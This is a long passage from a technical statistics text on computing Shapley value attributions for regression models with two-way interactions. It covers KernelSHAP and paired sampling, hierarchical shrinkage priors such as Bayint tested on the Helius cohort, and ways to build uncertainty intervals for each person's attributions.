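KernelSHAP, which is also due to Lundberg and Lee, obtains the attributions from a regression on coalitions. Each coalition is one row of data. The predictors are $p$ indicators that equal 1 for known variables and 0 for absent ones, and the outcome is $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$. The coefficients minimise

$$\sum_{S} \frac{p-1}{\binom{p}{|S|}\,|S|\,(p-|S|)}\Bigl(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j\Bigr)^2$$

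over all coalitions except the empty and the full one, subject to the condition that they sum to the person's prediction minus the mean prediction. With these weights, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, even though a sum of separate effects may fit the coalition values badly. The weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With 14 variables, a coalition of one has 924 times the weight of a coalition of seven.

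Person A has two rows with equal weight. Knowing only age raises the expected prediction by 0.20, and knowing only BMI lowers it by 0.10. We therefore minimise $(0.20 - \phi_1)^2 + (-0.10 - \phi_2)^2$ subject to $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = -0.20$. Substituting $\phi_2 = -0.20 - \phi_1$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $\phi_1 = 0.05$ and $\phi_2 = -0.25$.

With many variables, we draw coalitions at random with probabilities proportional to their weights, then fit an ordinary regression to the sample with the same condition on the sum. If the only coalition sampled for A were {age}, the result would be 0.20 for age and −0.40 for BMI, the same as from an ordering with age first.

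In *Shapley Values*, Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) show that the estimates are approximately normal in large samples and derive their standard errors. In an example with four variables, they repeated the sampling 1,000 times at each of several sample sizes, and their formula for the standard errors matched the observed spread with as few as 256 draws. They also show that the estimator is not strictly unbiased, because a sample may by chance contain too few distinct coalitions to determine the coefficients, but the bias was negligible in their example.

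They also compared KernelSHAP with permutation sampling, drawing samples in pairs for both. In an example with ten variables, permutation sampling was clearly more accurate for the same number of draws. But a pair of orderings requires about $2p$ coalition values, while a pair of coalitions requires only two. After adjusting for this, they found KernelSHAP more efficient.

### Why pairs work

Pairing a coalition $S$ with its complement $S^c$, the set of all variables not in $S$, makes KernelSHAP exact for models of order two as well. Mayer and Wüthrich show that a paired regression in effect replaces the outcome $v(S)$ by

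$$\frac{v(S) + v(\text{all}) - v(S^c)}{2},$$

with $v(\emptyset)$ set to zero. Consider a joint effect $a$ that appears only when both $j$ and $k$ are known. This expression equals $a$ if $S$ contains both variables, $a/2$ if it contains one, and zero if it contains neither. Each variable thus adds $a/2$ on its own, and the interaction has turned into two separate effects, which a regression on indicators fits perfectly. Any $p-1$ linearly independent coalitions and their complements are then enough, and there is no need to draw them at random.

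This also gives a test of the model's order. If two sets of paired coalitions, or two pairs of orderings, give different attributions, the model must have interactions among three or more variables. Agreement is only weak evidence that it has none, because the two may agree by chance or miss an interaction that is negligible for that person.

For models of higher order, the paired methods are no longer exact, and they distribute their errors differently across variables. Mayer and Wüthrich give an example with five variables in which the first two interact only with each other and the other three have a more complex joint effect. A single pair of orderings gave the exact values for the first two variables, −0.8153 and −0.1830, while KernelSHAP with 100 pairs gave −0.8593 for the first. Mayer and Wüthrich state the result for groups of variables that do not interact with one another. By the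 term-by-term argument, a pair of orderings is also exact for every variable that appears only in terms of order one or two, even if its partners also appear in three-way products. If a regression has all two-way products and a single three-way product, paired orderings leave Monte Carlo error only in the attributions of the three variables in that three-way product.

*PolySHAP* explains why pairing also helps when it is not exact. The method fits a polynomial to the sampled coalition values, with coefficients for pairs or larger groups of variables, and splits each coefficient equally among the variables in its group. The paper proves that paired KernelSHAP gives the same attributions as a second-order polynomial fitted to the same coalitions, whatever the order of the model, as long as there are enough coalitions to fit the polynomial. Pairing therefore accounts for all two-way interactions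 without estimating their coefficients. With 101 variables, there would be 5,050 of them to estimate.

*PolySHAP* also conjectures that the pattern continues, so with paired coalitions a polynomial of order three gives the same result as one of order four, and so on. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves this. It splits the value function into an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two. The even part has no effect on the Shapley values because, in that part, the contribution of $j$ to $S$ is the negative of its contribution to $R$, and the two cancel because they have equal weight in the Shapley formula. Pairing separates the two parts in the regression, so even variation no longer enters the estimated attributions.

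### Benchmark results

The *PolySHAP* experiments cover 30 predictions in each of 15 explanation tasks. The tasks have 8 to 101 variables and mostly involve random forests and neural networks. The table shows the mean squared error for four of the tasks. Errors can be compared only within a row, because the outcomes have different units.

| Task (variables) | Permutation, unpaired | Permutation, paired | KernelSHAP, unpaired | KernelSHAP, paired | Order-three polynomial, paired |
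|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (8) | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Census income (14) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Film reviews (14) | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crime rates (101) | 3.9 | 0.64 | 3.5 | 0.57 | – |

Pairing reduced KernelSHAP's error about eightfold for house prices and elevenfold for census income. Adding three-way terms reduced it more than 60-fold further in both cases. Neither step helped much for film reviews, where the model is a neural network with 14 words as input, which suggests that interactions among many words matter. For crime rates, a full polynomial of order three would have more than 170,000 coefficients, far more than the coalitions evaluated in the experiments.

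These models are harder to explain than a regression with two-way products, for which all three paired columns would show zero apart from rounding. The results are more relevant to probabilities from a logistic regression, which have interactions of every order, though the higher ones may be weak. Suppose the log-odds of a disease are −4 plus 2 for each of three independent risk factors, each present in half of the population. On the probability scale, each factor has an attribution of 0.179 for someone with all three. A single pair of orderings gives 0.173, 0.190 and 0.173. The error is small, but a reader might wrongly conclude that one factor matters more than the others.

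Newer methods try to include important higher-order interactions without fitting all of them. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues fit only the odd terms that a preliminary tree model selects. On the crime data, with about 11,000 coalitions, their method had a mean squared error of 0.13, compared with 0.75 for an improved version of KernelSHAP and 2.7 for permutation sampling. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) fit a tree model to the coalition values, compute its attributions and interactions exactly, and then use the same coalitions to estimate what the tree model missed. They recommend this correction mainly when there are fewer than 30 variables. These methods are designed for large models whose structure is unknown, so there is little reason to use them when the regression coefficients are known.

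### Background rows and reported errors

Averaging over only part of the background data adds a second Monte Carlo error, which remains even when every coalition is included. The R function *permshap* uses 200 background rows by default, and its values for up to eight variables are exact only with respect to those rows. In the worked model, with age and BMI jointly Gaussian, a random set of 200 rows gives A's age attribution a standard error of 0.020. This is larger than the error from sampling 100 orderings with the full background data, and sampling more orderings does not reduce it. With 1,000 rows, the standard error is 0.009. The closed formula avoids this error because it uses the background data only through means and covariances, which are quick to compute from the whole sample.

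Software often computes more predictions than a model of order two requires. According to the SHAP documentation, the permutation method always goes through an ordering of the variables in both directions, and one such cycle is exact for models with interactions up to second order. But the older interface runs ten cycles by default. With 14 variables and 200 background rows, ten cycles take 60,000 predictions per person, while one cycle takes 6,000 and gives the same result for a model of order two.

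When the attributions are not exact, we need a standard error to decide whether the sample was large enough. *permshap* reports one when it has to sample. If we compute it ourselves from paired orderings, we have to count each pair as one observation. Treating 50 pairs as 100 independent orderings would give A's age a standard error of 0.015, although every pair gives an attribution of exactly 0.05.

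### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the order of the model, the scale of the prediction and whether we have the coefficients. The last column shows the number of coalition values needed to explain one person with 14 variables.

| Situation | Method | Coalition values |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way products, coefficients available, linear predictor | Closed formula | None |
| Order at most two, only predictions available | One ordering and its reverse | 28 |
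| Order three or four | Hu and Wang's formula | 212 |
| Order five or six | Hu and Wang's formula | 940 |
| Probability scale, unknown order or conditional value function | All coalitions, or paired sampling | 16,384, or as many as the desired precision requires |

Every row except the last assumes the marginal or the baseline value function. For the last row, it is better to evaluate all coalitions when feasible, as Mayer and Wüthrich did for ten variables on an ordinary computer. For larger problems, paired KernelSHAP is a reasonable default, or paired orderings if only a few variables take part in higher-order interactions. We should keep sampling until the Monte Carlo error is small compared with the uncertainty from the estimated coefficients. An exact method is worth some extra effort if we want intervals, because we may have to repeat the calculation for thousands of plausible sets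 of coefficients.

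## Fitting the model so that its uncertainty can be used

Even an exactly computed attribution is only as accurate as the coefficients in it. With 14 variables, one variable's attribution can depend on 14 coefficients, its own and those of its 13 products with the other variables. A sample of ordinary size contains little information about most of them.

### Too many coefficients for the data

In least squares, the variance of the fitted prediction, averaged over the people in the sample, is $\sigma^2 k/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $k$ the number of coefficients including the intercept, and $n$ the number of people. In the worked model, if age and BMI are jointly Gaussian, the regression explains 0.26 of the variance of cholesterol and leaves 0.74 as noise. If we fit its four coefficients to 1,000 people, the typical standard error of a prediction is 0.05. With the same noise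 and the 100 coefficients of the cholesterol model described earlier, it is 0.27, and with 56 coefficients and 200 people it is 0.46. Person A's prediction is only 0.20 below the mean, so the last two standard errors are larger than the difference we want to explain. Errors are larger for new people and grow rapidly as $k$ approaches $n$. When $k$ exceeds $n$, least squares has no unique solution.

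Shrinkage lowers the variance at the price of some bias. If a standardised predictor is uncorrelated with the others and its coefficient has a normal prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2\tau^2$, the posterior mean is the least-squares estimate multiplied by

$$s = \frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2 + 1}.$$

The effect on intervals depends on which coefficients we shrink. Suppose the true coefficient is three standard errors from zero. With $s = 0.5$, a 95 per cent credible interval covers the true value in only 41 per cent of samples, because the bias is larger than the half-width of the interval. With $s = 0.9$, coverage is 95 per cent. If the true coefficient is zero, the interval with $s = 0.5$ covers it in more than 99 per cent of samples. *To select or not to select* (2026) shows analytically that coverage can also fall far below the nominal level under a prior that shrinks all coefficients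 jointly.

We therefore want strong shrinkage for noise and weak shrinkage for real effects, which a single penalty cannot provide. In the 2023 preprint of their article, van de Wiel and colleagues tried ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, with one penalty for main effects and another for interactions. It estimated most coefficients about as well as their own method but did worse on the strongest interactions, probably because the penalty shared by all interactions shrank them too much.

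### Selecting terms first

A popular alternative is to fit a model with main effects only, keep the significant ones, and add products only among those. The result then depends on a hard cut-off. A main effect whose true size is 1.96 standard errors passes a 5 per cent test in half of all samples. If two variables have effects of this size and their estimates are independent, their product is eligible in a quarter of samples. The intervals from the final model do not account for this selection.

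In the worked model, BMI has no main effect, so it passes the first test in only about 9 per cent of samples, however large they are. In the rest, the two-step approach drops the strongest term in the model. The pass rate is above 5 per cent because the omitted product makes the noise larger for people with extreme BMIs, which the usual standard error does not account for. On real data, van de Wiel and colleagues found that the two-step approach estimated many coefficients worse than their method did and none clearly better.

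The lasso adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Applied to all main effects and products, it ignores how they are related. Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2013), in *A lasso for hierarchical interactions*, add the requirement that an interaction may enter only together with both of its main effects, a rule known as strong hierarchy or strong heredity. Weak heredity requires only one of the two. Their penalty can be written as

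$$\lambda\sum_j \max\Bigl\{|\beta_j|,\ \sum_{k \ne j}|\beta_{jk}|\Bigr\} + \lambda\sum_{j<k}|\beta_{jk}| .$$

If the fit gives the product of age and BMI a coefficient of 0.40, any main effect of BMI between −0.40 and 0.40 adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't hold the main effect at exactly zero, and BMI gets whatever small coefficient fits the noise.

In *Learning interactions through hierarchical group-lasso regularization*, Lim and Hastie (2013) reach strong hierarchy another way. They group each product with extra copies of its two main effects and penalise the size of the whole group, so that its coefficients are either all zero or all nonzero. Van de Wiel and colleagues used this version for their comparison.

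Bien and colleagues tested the hierarchical lasso on simulated data with 100 people, 30 variables and 435 possible products. It predicted best when the true model was hierarchical. It also beat the ordinary lasso when the only interactions were between variables without main effects. Main effects made up three quarters of the signal in that setting, and the ordinary lasso had trouble finding them among the 435 products. The ordinary lasso did better when the true model had interactions but no main effects. When the true model was not hierarchical, a stepwise method that added products only between variables already selected did hardly better than a model without interactions. Bien and colleagues chose each method's tuning parameter using the true means, which an analyst does not have.

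Selecting the terms well does not give us uncertainty intervals. A lasso estimate may be exactly zero in one sample and far from zero in the next, so we cannot just put a standard error around it. Refitting the selected terms by least squares gives standard errors, but they don't account for the fact that the same data were used to select the terms. Van de Wiel and colleagues note that formal inference for the hierarchical lasso needs either strong assumptions about how many effects are zero or extensive resampling.

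### The linked-shrinkage prior

Their own model, Bayint, keeps all the products and replaces the hierarchy rule with a softer one in the prior:

$$\beta_j \sim N(0,\ \sigma^2\tau_j^2), \qquad \beta_{jk} \sim N(0,\ \sigma^2\tau_j\tau_k\tau_{\text{int}}),$$

$$\tau_j \sim C^+(0,1), \qquad \tau_{\text{int}} \sim U(0.01,\ 1).$$

The second argument of each normal distribution is a variance. The intercept has a normal prior with standard deviation 10, and $\sigma^2$ has an inverse-gamma prior with parameters 1 and 0.001.

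Each variable has its own scale $\tau_j$, with a half-Cauchy prior, $C^+(0,1)$. This prior has a median of 1 and puts about 6 per cent of its probability below 0.1 and another 6 per cent above 10, so a coefficient can be almost zero or very large, depending on the data. The product $\tau_j\tau_k$ links an interaction to its two main effects. The prior allows a large interaction when both scales are large and pulls it strongly towards zero when both are small. The common factor $\tau_{\text{int}}$ reflects the belief that interactions are on average weaker than main effects. Its lower limit of 0.01 prevents the model from removing all interactions at once.

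In the cholesterol model, these 15 scales control the shrinkage of 99 coefficients. The estimate of $\tau_j$ depends on the variable's main effect and all its interactions, so each influences how much the others are shrunk. For example, a variable's main effect is shrunk less if the variable has several clear interactions.

Van de Wiel and colleagues also describe three variants. Bayint\* fixes $\tau_{\text{int}}$ at 1, which helps detect strong interactions. Bayintadd replaces $\tau_j\tau_k$ by $(\tau_j^2 + \tau_k^2)/2$, so one strong variable is enough to keep an interaction from being shrunk heavily. Bay0int gives the main effects uninformative priors and shrinks only the interactions, which removes the link between the two.

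The formula for $s$ shows how the first two variants differ from Bayint. The table gives the factor that multiplies an interaction's least-squares estimate in a sample of 1,000 people, if $\tau$ is 0.3 for a strong variable and 0.01 for a weak one, and $\tau_{\text{int}}$ is 0.5 except in Bayint\*. These factors apply when the product has unit variance and is uncorrelated with the other predictors.

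| Variables in the product | Bayint | Bayint\* | Bayintadd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| One strong, one weak | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Both weak | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

### When the link helps and when it hurts

The link helps if strong interactions tend to involve variables with strong main effects. Bien and colleagues quote the statistician David Cox's view that "large component main effects are more likely to lead to appreciable interactions". Bayint is most likely to miss an interaction between two variables that have no main effects and no other interactions, because only that interaction can raise either variable's scale. Van de Wiel and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest Bay0int for such cases, although it estimates the main effects less well.

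The product in the worked model combines a strong variable with a weak one, which puts it in the middle row of the table, but it would not stay there. With 1,000 people, a coefficient of 0.40 is about 15 standard errors from zero, so the data would push BMI's scale up. BMI's main effect and any other interactions involving BMI would then be shrunk too little. With a weaker interaction or a smaller sample, BMI's scale would stay small and much of the interaction would be lost.

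Whether a model satisfies strong heredity also depends on where we put each variable's zero. The worked model satisfies it in raw units but not after standardising. Bien and colleagues use this dependence to argue for hierarchy, because a main effect of exactly zero would require a special origin, and there is seldom reason to believe in one. Their argument supports keeping main effects in the model, but it doesn't show that a small main effect at the average implies small interactions. Linking the size of interactions to the size of main effects works against variables that raise the outcome in some people and lower it in others, as BMI does here on either side of the average age.

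Griffin and Brown (2013), in *Hierarchical sparsity priors for regression models*, had already linked the scales, using a product for strong heredity and an average for weak heredity. Their prior also gives every interaction its own scale. Bayint doesn't, so it hardly shrinks a useless interaction between two strong variables unless $\tau_{\text{int}}$ is small, and a small $\tau_{\text{int}}$ shrinks the useful interactions too. But Bayint is simpler, with far fewer scales to estimate.

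Statisticians still disagree about how firm the link should be:

- Schultz and Taylor-Rodriguez (2026), in *Inherited Local Shrinkage for Adaptive Functional Form Discovery*, make it a strict limit, so that the local scale of an interaction cannot exceed that of either main effect.
- Aguilar, Kohns and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal R2 Priors for Structured Variance Allocation*, turn a similar limit into a preference that the data can override. They report better estimates and predictions than with existing priors, even when heredity fails.
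- *B-SLIM* (2026), a model of how treatment effects differ between people, has no link. Each coefficient has its own half-Cauchy scale, and the interactions share one more.

Schultz and Taylor-Rodriguez compared four methods on 500 simulated datasets of 30 observations each, with a true model that satisfied heredity. Their method found 89 per cent of the real terms and wrongly included 28 per cent of the others. The hierarchical lasso found 98 per cent but wrongly included 57 per cent. Griffin and Brown's prior, the closest relative of Bayint in this comparison, had the lowest rates of both, at 72 and 23 per cent. A horseshoe prior, which has a local scale for every coefficient and one global scale but no link, found 85 per cent and wrongly included 42 per cent. A link can thus reduce false detections considerably when heredity holds, but the comparison measured only selection, not whether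 the intervals are valid.

### Two simulations

Van de Wiel and colleagues first tested Bayint on simulated data in which the predictors explained about half of the variance. The first simulation had 200 people and 10 moderately correlated variables with their 45 pairwise products. Five main effects and 13 interactions were real. In six of these interactions both variables had main effects, in four only one did, and in three neither did. The second simulation had 500 people, added four noise variables, which brought the number of products to 91, and made some of the real effects stronger. Each simulation used 50 datasets.

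Bayint and the hierarchical lasso predicted about equally well, and better than the other methods. Bayint generally estimated the real interactions very well, including two of the three between variables without main effects. Those two shared a variable, so each helped to raise that variable's scale. The hierarchical lasso was slightly worse at estimating the real interactions and the large main effects, but better at shrinking the interactions that were truly zero.

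Bayint was best at selecting both main effects and interactions. The hierarchical lasso did poorly because each selected interaction brought in both of its main effects, which produced many false positives. A stricter penalty removed these but also real effects. Setting the lasso's small coefficients to zero after fitting improved its results, but not to the level of the other methods.

### The Helius cohort

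The cholesterol model described earlier comes from the Helius cohort of 21,570 people. Besides ethnicity and the four noise variables, the predictors were age, gender, smoking, pack-years, coffee consumption and BMI. The second outcome was the logarithm of systolic blood pressure. Van de Wiel and colleagues fitted all 99 coefficients by least squares to the whole cohort and treated the estimates as the true values. They then drew 25 nearly non-overlapping training sets of 1,000 people and checked how well each method recovered these values.

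They coded ethnicity with contrasts of −1, 0 and 1 instead of comparing every group with a reference group. The coding matters under shrinkage, as Kowal and Lee (2026) explain in *Priors and parameterizations for Bayesian regression with categorical variables and interactions*. With a reference group, shrinkage pulls the estimates for all other groups towards it. In the earlier smoking example, shrinking the coefficient of former smokers to zero would merge them with whichever group was the reference, either people who never smoked or current smokers.

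For both outcomes, Bayint estimated the strong main effects best. The hierarchical lasso and a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each coefficient some probability of being exactly zero, shrank the weak main effects for cholesterol a little better. The horseshoe estimated the strong interactions for cholesterol as well as Bayint did, but its estimates of the weak ones were noisier.

Bayint's mean squared prediction error was on average 17.9 per cent lower than the hierarchical lasso's for cholesterol and 26 per cent lower for blood pressure. It was lower in 22 of the 25 training sets for cholesterol and in 24 for blood pressure. This measure compares each prediction with the one from the full-cohort coefficients, so it excludes the noise in people's actual cholesterol. If the noise variance were 0.75 and the hierarchical lasso's error were 0.04, a 17.9 per cent reduction in that error would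 lower the total error, including noise, by less than 1 per cent. The measure without noise is more relevant for attributions, because they divide the prediction rather than the outcome.

Interactions mattered less for predicting the outcomes themselves. Bayint explained moderately more of the variance in cholesterol than a regression with main effects only, but hardly more of the variance in blood pressure. It predicted cholesterol slightly better than a tuned random forest, and blood pressure clearly better. With 5,000 people in the training set, the random forest predicted about as well as Bayint.

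To compare how well the methods select effects, van de Wiel and colleagues set each method's threshold so that either 10 or 20 per cent of its detections were false. The table shows sensitivity, the share of real effects detected. The adaptive lasso penalises a coefficient less if its least-squares estimate is large.

| Outcome | False discovery rate | Bayint | Hierarchical lasso | Adaptive lasso | Horseshoe | Spike-and-slab |
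|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol | 0.10 | 0.490 | 0.293 | 0.180 | 0.233 | 0.267 |
| Cholesterol | 0.20 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.283 | 0.330 | 0.350 |
| Blood pressure | 0.10 | 0.451 | 0.474 | 0.343 | 0.306 | 0.394 |
| Blood pressure | 0.20 | 0.540 | 0.506 | 0.391 | 0.343 | 0.443 |

At the stricter rate, the hierarchical lasso and Bayint practically tied for blood pressure, detecting about 6.6 and 6.3 of the 14 effects that counted as real per training set. For cholesterol, Bayint detected 5.9 of 12 and the hierarchical lasso 3.5. Even the best method missed about half of the real effects, so failing to detect an interaction in data from 1,000 people is weak evidence that there is none.

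These data suit the link well. Every interaction that counted as real involved at least one variable with a real main effect, and many involved only one. This probably explains why a soft link did better than a rule that forces in both main effects. The link would do less well in data with many interactions between variables that have no main effects.

Van de Wiel and colleagues were also comparing their own method with its competitors on two outcomes from one cohort. They ran the hierarchical lasso with its default cross-validated penalty, although the lasso is mainly meant for screening very large numbers of variables. The evidence convinces me that linking the shrinkage helps in data like these, but I would want an independent test before expecting gains of 17.9 or 26 per cent elsewhere.

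The evidence on how well Bayint's intervals cover single coefficients is less direct. Van de Wiel and colleagues cite their earlier work on local shrinkage without the link, in which they found rather good coverage with few variables. They caution that coverage depends on the number of variables relative to the sample size and on how strongly the variables correlate.

Fitting Bayint to data from 1,000 people takes about three minutes on one core of an ordinary computer and produces 25,000 draws from the posterior distribution. Each draw is a complete set of coefficients from which we can compute every person's attributions. The model runs in RStan, a general-purpose program for Bayesian models, so it is easy to change the prior or switch to a yes-or-no or survival outcome. Fitting is probably too slow for data with many variables and many people, and the faster approximations in RStan gave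 unsatisfactory results.

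## From coefficient uncertainty to an interval for each person

Another sample would give the worked model slightly different coefficients, and so different attributions. A's attribution for age is only 0.05, so a small change could reverse its sign. An attribution's uncertainty is easy to calculate in a regression with two-way products. If we hold the person and the background data fixed, the attribution is a weighted sum of coefficients, and the variance of a weighted sum has an exact formula.

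### The attribution as a weighted sum

For centred variables, with $\sigma_{jk}$ for the mean of the product $X_jX_k$, we can write the closed formula as

$$\phi_j = x_j\,\beta_j + \sum_{k \ne j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_jx_k - \sigma_{jk})\,\beta_{jk} = a'\beta .$$

Here $\beta$ is the vector of all coefficients and $a$ is the vector of their weights. The main-effect coefficient of variable $j$ has weight $x_j$. Each interaction coefficient involving $j$ has a weight of half the difference between the person's product and the mean product, and all other coefficients have weight zero. For A's age, the weights are 1 for $\beta_1$ and (−1 − 0.25)/2 = −0.625 for $\beta_{12}$, which gives 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 as before.

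Let $V$ be the covariance matrix of the estimated coefficients, with their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_j) = a'Va .$$

This formula involves no approximation. By contrast, *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020) divides $R^2$ among the variables and has to use the delta method, which approximates a curved function by its tangent. Averages of squared attributions over a population are not linear in the coefficients either, and Whitehouse and colleagues have to correct for bias before computing intervals for them.

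We need the whole matrix $V$, because standard errors alone can be badly misleading. Suppose that $\beta_1$ has a standard error of 0.05 and $\beta_{12}$ one of 0.08, with uncorrelated errors. If we record BMI as $z = x_2 + 3$, the coefficient of age becomes $\beta_1 - 3\beta_{12}$. Its standard error rises to 0.245, and its covariance with the interaction coefficient is −0.0192. The weights for A's age are now 1 and 2.375, so the variance is

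$$0.0601 + 2.375^2 \times 0.0064 - 2 \times 2.375 \times 0.0192 = 0.005,$$

the same as under the original coding. Leaving out the covariance would give an interval from −0.56 to 0.66, more than four times too wide.

If we stack the weights for all variables as the rows of a matrix $A$, the attributions have the covariance matrix $AVA'$. In *Explaining the Uncertain*, Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023) derive a result of the same form for Gaussian processes, which are Bayesian models where the values of the regression function at any set of points are jointly normal. They apply a fixed matrix to the uncertain coalition values, so the attributions are jointly normal too. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) calculates the attributions' mean and covariance matrix exactly, without going through all coalitions, for Gaussian processes that split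 into components for single variables and groups of variables.

Chau and colleagues also warn against applying the Shapley formula to the variances of the coalition values. This does not give the variance of the attribution, because it ignores the covariances between coalition values. For C, if we treat the intercept as known, the variance of the coalition value is 0.0004 when no variables' values are known and zero for every other coalition. The formula would then give each variable a variance of −0.0002, which is impossible.

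### Age for persons A, B and C

The attributions of age below use the same standard errors of 0.05 and 0.08, and their 95 per cent intervals extend 1.96 standard errors either way.

| Person | Weight of $\beta_1$ | Weight of $\beta_{12}$ | Attribution | Standard error | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.625 | 0.05 | 0.071 | −0.09 to 0.19 |
| B | 1 | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.058 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
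| C | 0 | −0.125 | −0.05 | 0.010 | −0.07 to −0.03 |

A and B are the same age, so the error in $\beta_1$ affects them equally. A's interval is wider because A's product of age and BMI (−1) is further from the mean (0.25) than B's (1). In general, intervals are wide for people with unusual values, whether or not their attributions are large. Someone two standard deviations above average in both variables has an attribution of 1.35 for age, with a standard error of 0.18.

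C's interval is narrow because C's age is average, so the main-effect coefficient has no weight and the interaction coefficient has little. The interval excludes zero because C's attribution is −0.125 times $\beta_{12}$, and $\beta_{12}$ is five standard errors from zero. If we are sure that age and BMI interact and are correlated in the population, we are equally sure that C's attribution is negative.

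If an interval excludes zero, we know the sign of the effect but not whether the effect is large enough to matter. The interval for C's age excludes zero, yet age lowers C's prediction by at most 0.07 standard deviations of cholesterol. The interval for A's age includes zero but also values as high as 0.19. To judge the size of an effect, we have to compare the whole interval with a difference that would matter in practice.

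We can compare two people in the same way, by subtracting one person's weights from the other's. B's attribution for age minus A's is exactly $\beta_{12}$, estimated at 0.40 with an interval from 0.24 to 0.56. The standard error of this difference is 0.08, whereas treating the two attributions as independent would give 0.092.

If the main-effect coefficient of BMI also has a standard error of 0.05, and its error is uncorrelated with those of the other coefficients, the interval for the BMI attribution runs from −0.39 to −0.11 for A and from 0.04 to 0.26 for B. A's low BMI therefore clearly lowers the prediction, but the sign of A's age attribution remains unknown. The errors of A's two attributions have a correlation of 0.5 because both depend on $\beta_{12}$. The attributions sum to −0.20, with an interval from −0.44 to 0.04, so we can be more certain that BMI lowers A's prediction than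 that the prediction is below average.

### Least squares

If the sample is large compared with the number of coefficients, ordinary least squares is enough.

1. Fit the regression with all its products, and keep the estimated coefficients $\hat\beta$ and their estimated covariance matrix $\hat V$.
2. Compute the means of the variables and of their products in the background data.
3. Work out the weights $a$ for the person and the variable.
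4. Report $a'\hat\beta$ with the interval $a'\hat\beta \pm t\sqrt{a'\hat Va}$, where $t$ is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with $n-k$ degrees of freedom, for $n$ people and $k$ coefficients.

The interval has exact 95 per cent coverage for a fixed background if the model is correct and the noise is normal with constant variance. If the noise varies more for some people than for others, we should replace $\hat V$ with a robust covariance matrix, which uses each person's own squared residual. With many coefficients, the squared residuals underestimate the noise variance, by an average of 10 per cent for 100 coefficients and 1,000 people, so a version that corrects for this, such as HC3, is better. For logistic and Cox regression, the same steps give an approximate interval on the scale of the linear predictor, with the normal distribution in place of the t distribution.

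Shapley values divide the prediction among the variables, and each of these intervals reflects only the uncertainty in a variable's share. The intervals don't include the noise in the outcome, which has a standard deviation of 0.86 in the worked model, so A's actual cholesterol could easily be far from the prediction.

Interactions make least-squares intervals much wider. Suppose a model includes interactions between one variable and 13 others, and all variables are standardised, independent and Gaussian. Averaged over people, the 13 interaction coefficients then contribute 13/4 = 3.25 times as much variance to that variable's attribution as its main-effect coefficient. The typical standard error is therefore about twice that of a model without interactions and with the same noise, even if all the true interactions are zero. Shrinkage can reduce this widening.

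### Posterior draws

A Bayesian fit, such as one with the linked-shrinkage prior, gives posterior draws instead of a single covariance matrix.

1. Fit the model and keep the draws from the posterior distribution.
2. Compute the attribution from each draw, with the same weights $a$ every time.
3. Report the mean of these values, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95 per cent credible interval.

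For 100 people and 14 variables, 25,000 draws give 35 million attributions. Each is a sum of at most 14 terms, so computing them all takes little time.

The attribution is linear in the coefficients, so its posterior mean is the attribution computed from their posterior means. The interval cannot be computed the same way. Inserting the ends of the two coefficients' intervals would give A's age a range from −0.15 to 0.25 instead of −0.09 to 0.19, because this assumes that both coefficients take their extreme values at the same time.

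Draws also include uncertainty about how strongly to shrink the coefficients. *Think before you shrink* (Van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues, 2023) divides the variance of a coefficient into two parts, its average variance when the penalty is known and the variance of its estimate as the penalty changes. An analysis that chooses one penalty and treats it as known leaves out the second part. In Helius samples of 50 people, the estimated ridge penalty differed between samples by factors of roughly 7 to 20.

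### Refitting on resampled data

The bootstrap simulates new samples by drawing people from the existing one. It is useful when the fitting method does not give a reliable covariance matrix, and it can also account for uncertainty in the background data.

1. Draw $n$ people with replacement from the sample of $n$.
2. Refit the model, including any choice of penalty or selection of terms.
3. Recompute the background means from the resampled people.
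4. Compute the attribution for the same person as before, starting from the person's values in raw units, because the means and standard deviations used for standardising change.
5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Resampling only the background while keeping the fitted model would leave out the largest source of error. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, criticize several existing methods for Shapley intervals for this reason. The intervals from those methods cover the true Shapley values of one fixed model, so they are too narrow for conclusions about the relationship in the population.

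Refitting can be slow. For the linked-shrinkage model, 1,000 refits would take about 50 hours on one core, and the model's posterior draws already provide intervals without them. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) constructs intervals from a single fit. It refits models on bootstrap samples only to check whether attributions with wider intervals vary more across refits.

The bootstrap does not guarantee correct coverage either. A resample contains only about 63 per cent of the people, some of them several times, so with many coefficients the refitted models are less stable than the original. Flaxman and colleagues applied 100 bootstrap resamples to their own causal attribution method and found that the confidence intervals were not calibrated. The bootstrap standard deviations still tracked the actual errors, with rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.90. Their method is a neural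 network rather than a regression, but the result shows that the bootstrap spread can identify the least reliable attributions even when the intervals have the wrong coverage.

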